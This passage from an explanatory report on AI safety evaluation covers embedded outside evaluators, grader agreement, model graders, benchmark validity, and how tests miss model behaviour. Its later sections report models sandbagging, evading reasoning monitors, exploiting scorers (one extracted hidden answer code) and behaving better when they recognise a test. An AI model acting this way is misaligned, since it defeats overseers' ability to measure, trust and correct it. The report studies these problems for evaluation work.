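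It argues that a model can do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. An outsider who can only send prompts to the model sees none of this. Test results from a finished version are even harder to trust when the model recognises that it is being tested.

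Embedding also combines expertise. Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. But understanding scheming takes other skills, which an outside group can develop by working with several companies. The group can also examine confidential material and publish only its conclusion, which gives the public an independent judgement without revealing the company's secrets. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it would be among the organisations doing this work, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

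Five days before Apollo's post, the Washington research institute Brookings published an article on how to make the results of such access useful. Its title, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), makes the opposing point. An evaluator who can open every file still has to know which claim to check, what the files would contain if the claim were false, and how to examine enough of them to find it.

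More people and more time would have helped the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but more files would not have helped much. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) At eight hours a day, they had 144 hours between them, enough to read about 8,600 records at one minute each if they did nothing else. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

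Apollo Research largely accepts this. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Access may be necessary for checking what happens during training but not enough to establish that a model is safe.

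On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its first four pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares their terms:

| Organisation | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
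| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its responses.) Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but says they fall well short of that promise, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for its computing, must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can ask Transluce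 to remove confidential information from its report.

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had reduced the scope of the whole evaluation to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer and that Apollo could request more access. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't tell who is right. The scope matters because Apollo is supposed to assess claims such as "training did not incentivise subversion". Records from part of one training run could disprove that claim but couldn't confirm it for the rest.

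Evaluators and companies also disagree about publication. Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that evaluators should control their own findings, but unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that in early October 2026 both companies were seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. Companies have a legitimate reason to protect trade secrets, but details of how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. Apollo and Transluce negotiated the right to say when restrictions affected their conclusions, which at least lets readers tell whether they found nothing or were not allowed to look.

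Existing rules do little to settle these disputes. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends, but doesn't require, that large developers use outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't define the term. In the United States, the companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A legal requirement would give evaluators more bargaining power, but it could also produce superficial audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

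### AI testers compared with specialists

Because specialists and time are scarce, developers and evaluators increasingly use AI systems to write tests, grade answers and search records. How well this works depends on the task.

Anthropic reported in 2023 that its models could write multiple-choice tests in minutes, while people took days or months. People still had to check the questions, since a model can invent facts or pass on its own biases. In a related experiment, Anthropic trained one set of models using attacks by people and another using attacks by a model, and human judges found the second set more harmless. This result is encouraging, but it measures how useful the attacks were for training, not how many failures they would reveal in a test.

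Models have come close to specialists on narrow questions about a subject. In the test of laboratory instructions, o1-preview was only four percentage points behind the human experts, and later models probably do better. But a model and an expert together can catch more errors than either alone. If the model misses 25% of errors, the expert misses 21%, and their misses are independent, together they miss only about 5% (0.25 × 0.21). If they tend to miss the same errors, a second reviewer helps much less. A developer who replaces the expert with a model loses this second check, and can't find out from the model alone which errors it tends to miss.

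AI systems have done less well at other work, such as grading replies in Japanese or conducting the simulated psychiatric consultations described earlier. Investigations without fixed questions may be harder still. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the reports from their AI agents were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing important details. This is one researcher's judgement rather than a measurement, but the agents were 2026 systems doing the kind of work that a specialist would otherwise do.

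Specialists can check this kind of work without repeating all of it. Suppose AI agents read 100,000 records and flag 2,000 as suspicious. Specialists could examine the most serious of the flagged records and a random sample of 300 from the 98,000 the agents passed. At ten minutes each, the sample takes 50 hours, about a third of the time the Hugging Face investigators had on site. If the specialists find no failures in the sample, they can use the rule of three to estimate that the failure rate among the passed records is below about 1%. That could still mean up to 980 missed failures, so the sample can show that the agents are generally reliable but can't rule out a rare disaster. The check also works only if the specialists can recognise a failure.

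## Judging outputs and interpreting scores

Specialists often disagree about whether the same answer is a failure. A test's score therefore depends partly on the rules for judging outputs and combining the judgements, and a reader who doesn't know those rules can easily misread the score.

### From transcript to score

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers, on subjects such as self-harm, medication and reliance on the chatbot. They turned the transcripts into a score in four steps:

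1. With the help of clinicians, they wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for good and bad answers. It has 22 criteria and went through 11 rounds of revision.
2. For each conversation, a language model acting as the grader decided which criteria applied. A criterion about medication, for example, matters only if medication comes up.
3. The grader rated the chatbot as pass, partial or fail on each of those criteria.
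4. The researchers combined the ratings. Each scenario had several versions, in which the teenager might accept help, decline it or push back. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version.

The overall failure rate was 43.3%. It fell to 24.9% when the chatbot's instructions said the user was a teenager and told it to put safety first.

The fourth step makes the rate much higher than the share of conversations that went wrong. Each scenario had about nine versions. If each version failed 6% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would fail in 43% of scenarios (1 − 0.94⁹). Real failures cluster, so the rate per conversation was probably well above 6%. It was 20 to 24% in the conversations used to compare teenagers who accepted help with those who declined it. Counting any failure makes sense if a chatbot should be safe however the teenager responds,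 but the 43.3% can't be compared with another study's rate per conversation.

The way partial ratings are counted also affects how large an improvement appears. With the added instructions, failures to discourage emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, while partial ratings rose from 42% to 67%. Full passes rose only from about 4% to 18%. A reader who counted partial answers as failures would therefore see a modest improvement, with the failure rate falling from about 96% to 82%.

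### Measuring agreement between graders

Inter-rater reliability is how far independent graders agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure for two graders is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each flagged outputs at the usual rate without reading them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

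Take two graders who each flag 5% of 1,000 outputs and agree on 94%:

| | Grader B flags | Grader B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Grader A passes | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of outputs by chance, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Nearly all the outputs they agreed on were ones that neither flagged. Both flagged only 20 of the 80 outputs that at least one flagged.

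The failure rate depends on how the team treats the 60 disputed outputs. It is 2% if both graders must flag an output and 8% if one flag is enough. If a third grader or a discussion settles each dispute, the rate will fall between the two. Any of these rules can be reasonable, but the choice can change the rate by a factor of four, so readers need to know which rule the team used.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots as counsellors, compared a model grader with two experts. The grader and the experts agreed on 77.9% to 86.8% of the cases, which the paper calls strong alignment, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39, or "fair" on a conventional scale.

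Kappa can mislead in the other direction because it depends on how common failures are. If the two graders in the example had each flagged half of the outputs and still agreed on 94%, kappa would have been 0.88. A low kappa on a test with few failures therefore doesn't prove that the graders were careless. Publishing the full table of agreements and disagreements avoids the problem.

The check on SAFE-Teen's model grader shows why the table matters. Ten clinicians graded 30 of the conversations, three to each conversation. At least two of the three agreed on 612 judgements, and the model matched 91% of these. But most of these judgements were about whether a criterion applied. For ratings of pass, partial or fail, Mock and colleagues had only 58 cases. On these, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.66, just below the 0.67 that Krippendorff considered the minimum for drawing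 conclusions. If a criterion applied in only those 58 cases, a grader that always answered "does not apply" would have matched the clinicians on 554 of 612 judgements, which is also 91%.

### Disagreement as error and as a difference in values

Graders may disagree because some of them made mistakes or because they have different standards. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found both views in interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm. His team held training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of grading to bring the experts closer to agreement. Another thought a benchmark should cover the full range of opinion, since people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes. The researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts,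 so the interviews can't show how common either view is. Only one person described the psychiatrists' difficulty.

There is a good case for treating disagreement between graders as error, since graders get tired, misread transcripts and misunderstand rubrics. If two people can't apply a criterion the same way, a developer can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a more lenient grader. Another of the five developers called reliability necessary for a valid test, though not sufficient.

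*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the opposing view. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight five-point scales. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. This percentage would be low even for careful raters if most of the replies were of similar quality, but their disagreements were too regular to be the result of carelessness.

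On one scale, three psychiatrists graded how clearly each reply set out the AI's limits. A strict psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 96% of those that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4. In an interview, the strict psychiatrist said a reply earned a high grade only if it reminded users that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist believed was right.

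Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements. That may be too strong for this example. A rubric could include two factual questions: whether the chatbot discloses that it is an AI, and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on the answers. Somebody would still have to decide which of the two to require, but readers could see and dispute that decision. Other judgments, such as how directive a chatbot should be with a suicidal user, are harder to break into factual questions. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts than about those on ADHD, though only by 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

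Graders sometimes disagree because the rubric doesn't say who might be harmed. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, raters appeared to have different people in mind when they judged harm to others. Giving every grader the same user profile, as Kempermann and colleagues did, would remove this source of disagreement.

A majority vote can hide a real difference in values. If 30% of a community considers a reply harmful, a panel of three people drawn at random will flag it by majority vote 22% of the time, and a panel of 101 will almost never flag it. A larger panel gives a more stable verdict, but the verdict no longer reflects the minority's view. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied this problem in labels that separate hate speech from merely offensive posts. The results suggest that models trained on majority labels become overconfident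 about posts that people disagree about. However, each post had only three labels, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a disagreement came from different standards or from one person misreading the post.

A team can distinguish inconsistent grading from real disagreement between graders by asking them to judge some of the same outputs again a few weeks later. If graders often contradict their earlier judgements, they need a clearer rubric or more training. If each grader is consistent but they differ from one another, further training would mostly teach them to follow one person's standard. In that case, the team should publish the share of graders who flagged each output. When the possible harm is severe, a developer could also decide in advance to look more closely at any output flagged by at least one expert in three.

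### Model graders and their errors

At ten minutes each, reading all of SAFE-Teen's conversations would take a person about 5,400 hours, so it is easy to see why researchers use model graders. But when failures are rare, even a fairly accurate grader produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's outputs are failures, and that the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 3% of good outputs:

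| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 90 |
| Good outputs | 9,900 | 297 |
| Total | 10,000 | 387 |

The measured failure rate is 3.87%, almost four times the true rate, and only 90 of the 387 flags, or 23%, are real failures.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Applied to failures, it is

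$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

In the example, this gives (3.87 − 3) / (90 − 3) = 0.87 / 87, or 1%.

To use the formula, testers estimate the grader's two error rates from a calibration set of outputs that people have also judged. If the grader wrongly flagged nine of 300 outputs that people judged good, the estimated false positive rate would be 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.6%. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from 0 to about 2.6%. Narrowing that range to within 0.3 percentage points of 1% would take human judgements of about 16,000 good outputs. People could get the same precision by grading a random sample of only about 4,200 outputs themselves. The correction is therefore more useful when failures are common.

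For rare failures, having people check the flagged outputs and a sample of the rest is often better, as with the records that AI agents search. Here, checking the 387 flagged outputs would identify the 90 real failures and show that the failure rate in the test was at least 0.9%.

The correction also depends on people having judged the calibration set correctly. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders agree or have a rule for settling disputes, which is a large assumption for judgements like those of the three psychiatrists.

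A grader's error rates can also differ from one system to another. A second chatbot might also fail 1% of the time, but mention dangers so often in its warnings that the grader wrongly flags 5% of its good answers. Its measured failure rate would be 5.85%. A tester who corrected this using the grader's error rates on the first chatbot would get 3.3% and conclude that the second chatbot is three times as dangerous.

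Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. With one grader, the denominator of the formula was 0.53 for one model's answers to biology questions and 0.18 for another's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Those were exam questions, but graders of safety tests can have uneven error rates too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.6% for jailbreak attempts on Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% for every other model.

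### How model graders compare with experts

The jailbreak study's automated grading was better at avoiding false alarms than at catching successful attacks. Compared with human labels on 600 attempts, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including 33% of those in biology. The human labelers were experts in red teaming, not in biology or chemistry, so they may have misjudged some of the technical answers.

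Model graders also miss serious failures in mental-health conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared four model graders with a consensus of clinicians. The graders caught between 77.4% and 84.9% of the cases that the clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. *aipsy-judge* (2026) concludes that none of three leading models is reliable enough to grade the safety of mental-health conversations on its own. But it compared the models with a psychologist's judgement, and the disagreement among the three psychiatrists suggests that the conclusion might have been different with another expert.

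Human graders aren't very consistent either. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between a model's safety ratings and those of individual human graders, compared with 0.41 between two human graders. The model may be more consistent than a single person, but these correlations don't show whether it catches failures that people miss or whether it is consistently too generous.

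*Mind Companion* (2026) describes a grader that gave GPT-5.2's therapeutic replies an average of 6.65 for overall quality, while human experts gave them 5.30. Both the grader and the experts ranked GPT-5.2 above the human therapist. Such a grader could help a developer choose between two systems, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether either one meets a minimum standard.

### Faulty test items

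Accurate grading can't make up for faulty test items, such as the MMLU questions with wrong answers in the key. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, grades a model's code by running tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, where such flaws are most likely to appear, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. If their tests rejected every correct solution and the rest of the benchmark were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a higher score could partly reflect memory.

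An audit of failed items can find tests that are too strict, but it will miss tests that are too lenient. Lenient tests are more dangerous in safety testing because nobody has a reason to check an unsafe answer that passed. Auditors should therefore also examine a random sample of passes, especially since some models exploit weaknesses in a scorer.

### What a score measures

A test with sound items and accurate graders can still measure the wrong thing, a problem known as poor construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical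 tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because the reviewers' agreement had a kappa of only 0.52 on a sample of 46 papers that they reviewed twice.

Several kinds of evidence can support a test's construct validity. For a benchmark of dangerous medical advice, they would include:

- Content validity: the items cover the range of situations that matter. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, whose convenient numbers make it a poor guide to how well a model handles large ones. A medical benchmark made from exam questions would similarly leave out patients who describe their symptoms badly.
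- Convergent validity: systems that do badly on the benchmark also do badly on other tests of dangerous medical advice.
- Discriminant validity: the score doesn't mainly reflect something else, such as willingness to answer. BBQ failed this check when models that weren't answering its questions appeared unbiased.
- Predictive validity: the score predicts what happens when people use the system.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes convergent and discriminant validity as the core of construct validity as originally conceived in psychological testing. But several safety benchmarks could agree closely because they share a limitation, such as testing only single messages. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% used single-turn exchanges.

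They also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Accounting for severity can change which system looks safer. If system A gives 10 mildly harmful answers in 1,000 and system B gives 2 very harmful ones, B is five times as safe by pass/fail rate. In a demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues used weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for increasing levels of severity. With those weights, A scores 10 × 0.1 = 1 and B scores 2 × 1 = 2, so B looks worse. The weights need a justification because changing them can reverse the result. If the most severe level had a weight of 0.4, B would score 0.8 and look slightly safer again.

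### Linking a score to real harm

A lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean proportionally less harm. Yu and colleagues show what a link between the two would require, using requests for copyrighted material as an example. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the relevant items in a benchmark. They imagine a platform with 3.6 million queries a year:

1. About 1% of the queries, or 36,000, are attempts to get around the safeguards.
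2. The model fails on 0.6% of these, which makes 216 failures.
3. About 0.2% of failures lead to legal action, or 0.43 cases a year.
4. Each case costs an average of $31,591, so the expected cost is about $13,600 a year.

Only the 0.6% comes from the benchmark. The other figures come from different sources, and an error in any of them carries through to the result. The first step uses the share of all jailbreak attempts, although only some would involve copyright, so the estimate is probably too high. Yu and colleagues present the estimate only as an order of magnitude. It also measures the cost to a company, which is easier to estimate than an injury to a user.

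The number of people who use a model can matter more than its score. In the demonstration on teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of cases involving suicide attempts. But the researchers estimated 20 times as many such replies a month from GPT-5.6 Sol, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These figures estimate exposure to inadequate replies, and nobody has counted how many teenagers came to harm.

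Companies have better data for filling in these steps. The industry developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on red teaming, records of real use and user feedback, which they could update as the product changed. Such evidence is closer to what happens to users, but outsiders can rarely check it. Public benchmarks are open to outsiders, but their makers may not know how they are used. One of the five makers didn't know whether anyone had adopted his benchmark, and only one of the five regularly updated theirs.

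The most direct evidence would come from following users after a release. If a developer has two versions with different scores and doesn't know which is safer in practice, it could randomly assign them to consenting users and later ask whether they delayed medical care or followed harmful advice. Suppose the worse version harms 1 user in 1,000 and the better one harms 1 in 2,000. By the formula for comparing two groups, the developer would need to follow about 47,000 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many, but a university team probably couldn't.

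## When a test misses what a model can or would do

Even a perfect grader can judge only what the model did during the test. A model may look less capable than it is because testers didn't find the right way to use it, or because it failed on purpose. A model that exploits the scoring program instead of doing the task usually looks more capable than it is, and one that recognises the test usually looks safer because it behaves better than it otherwise would.

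### Weak elicitation

Getting a model's best performance, known as elicitation, includes choosing the wording of prompts, supplying suitable tools and allowing enough attempts. If testers do too little of this, the score is too low. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt records a score of 20%, but a user who can make ten attempts and recognise a correct solution will solve about 89% of the problems (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

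When testers ask every model the same questions, part of the difference between two models' scores may only reflect how well the questions suit each model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same five questions, which they had chosen using GPT-4.1. When Li and colleagues instead picked the best questions for each model from a list of 20, scores rose by up to 0.08, though GPT-5.4's hardly changed.

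Testers look for weak elicitation by putting in more effort and checking whether the score keeps rising. In this study, the score levelled off at about five to seven questions per model. A plateau suggests that the score is near the model's limit, although a different method might still raise it. Outside testers with only a few days may never reach a plateau, especially as they often share a connection that limits how much they can run, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

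### Deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags, or fails on purpose, also gets a score that is too low. More elicitation may not help, because the model isn't trying to succeed. Researchers therefore test for sandbagging by giving the model a reason to fail and checking whether it does. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having its capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. Apollo also found that the goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was. The underperformance shows that GPT-5 can sandbag, but not how often it would do so on an ordinary test.

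A low score can't show whether a model is unable or unwilling to do better, so testers compare its scores on the same questions when it has a reason to do well and when it has a reason to do badly. A model that lacks the ability should do equally badly in both cases. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 learned that scoring above a threshold would block its release. In the control version, scoring below the threshold would block it. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about the evaluation, but only when it had an incentive to score badly.

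The released version of o3 sandbagged in 10.8% of runs. If a model that normally scores 80% answered wrongly on purpose in that share of runs, its average would fall to about 71%. Testers would need about 380 questions in each version of the test to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, based on the formula for comparing two groups.

Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra sandbags without being told to. Still, they mean that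 when such a monitor finds no sandbagging, this is weaker evidence that the model did its best. Reversing the incentive avoids this problem because it compares scores instead of relying on the model's reasoning, although a model that recognized the comparison could underperform in both versions.

### Exploiting the scorer

A scoring program looks for a sign of success, such as code that passes a set of checks. A model can sometimes produce that sign without doing the work, which raises its score unless testers notice.

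METR (2026) ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR uses the results to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It counts exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, as cheating. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended on how it counted those attempts:

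| Treatment of detected cheating | Task length completed half the time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on three and failing three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (4 of 7) if testers exclude the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rule places tasks of this length beyond the point where the model's success rate falls to 50%.

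Leaving out the cheating also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The tasks take people about a day at most, so estimates of 71 and 270 hours are far beyond anything METR tested. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's software and research abilities were probably not far beyond those of the best existing models.

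Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate a model, because it might have solved the problem honestly if it had found no shortcut. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers by unintended routes in BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. The correction lowered its overall score only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In METR's test, by contrast, the cheating affected a few long tasks on which the whole estimate depended.

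Closing loopholes and rerunning the tasks is therefore better than choosing a rule for how to count attempts in which the model cheated, but testers have to find the loopholes first. They can also state more clearly what is allowed, since METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats.

Sol cheated and tried to conceal misbehaviour, but METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional test before release can't rule this out, and that checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

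### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test rather than in real use, matters most in tests of propensity. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time when it takes a situation as real and 0.5% of the time when it takes it as a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured failure rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.5\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 1.4\%$$

If the model always recognizes real use as real, it fails 5% of the time in use, more than three times the 1.4% measured in testing. Running more tests would make the 1.4% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5%.

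A model can also appear to become safer by getting better at recognising tests. If a new version recognises 95% of tests but otherwise behaves the same, the measured failure rate falls to about 0.7%. The developer could then report that failures had halved, although nothing had changed for users.

For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about rules against covert misbehaviour. After the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the models' growing recognition of tests might have influenced this result. But recognition is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If the training hadn't changed what o3 did in situations it took as real, o3 would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests to bring the rate down that far.

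The same collaboration measured how evaluation awareness grew during an experimental training run for o3, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of these tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the share stayed at zero in capability tests, so the model hadn't simply started calling every test an alignment test.

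Measurements from 2026 suggest that models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. In Li and colleagues' study, the 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Because the researchers asked directly whether each record came from a test, they treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

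Models often recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Discarding the runs that mention a test would therefore correct very little. In 1,000 tests, the model in the example above would recognise 800. If it said so in 23 of them, removing those 23 would raise the measured failure rate from 1.40% to only 1.42%.

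### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can state in its output that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. In one scenario that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it began. In another, a test of whether o3 would falsify records, later training cut its reasoning about grading and oversight from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and its misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

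To show that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers need to change whether it believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the model's awareness of being evaluated and decreased when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened.

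A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who posts as peralice took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, and a model that is told it is in a test may react differently from one that works this out for itself.

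In a larger experiment, researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas together with a rule to follow. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. Many of these models were old or small, so the leading systems of 2026 may not show a gap of the same size. Anthropic says that awareness of being tested had so far only modestly affected the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, even though the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier ones.

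Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of six OpenAI models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. The study compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use. They mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

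The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they treated the warnings as suspicious. This is a correlation, and the cases in which models guessed wrong may have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen add that the real cases matched the test only approximately. Still, testers can't assume that the true failure rate is always higher than the measured one.

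### Making tests harder to recognise

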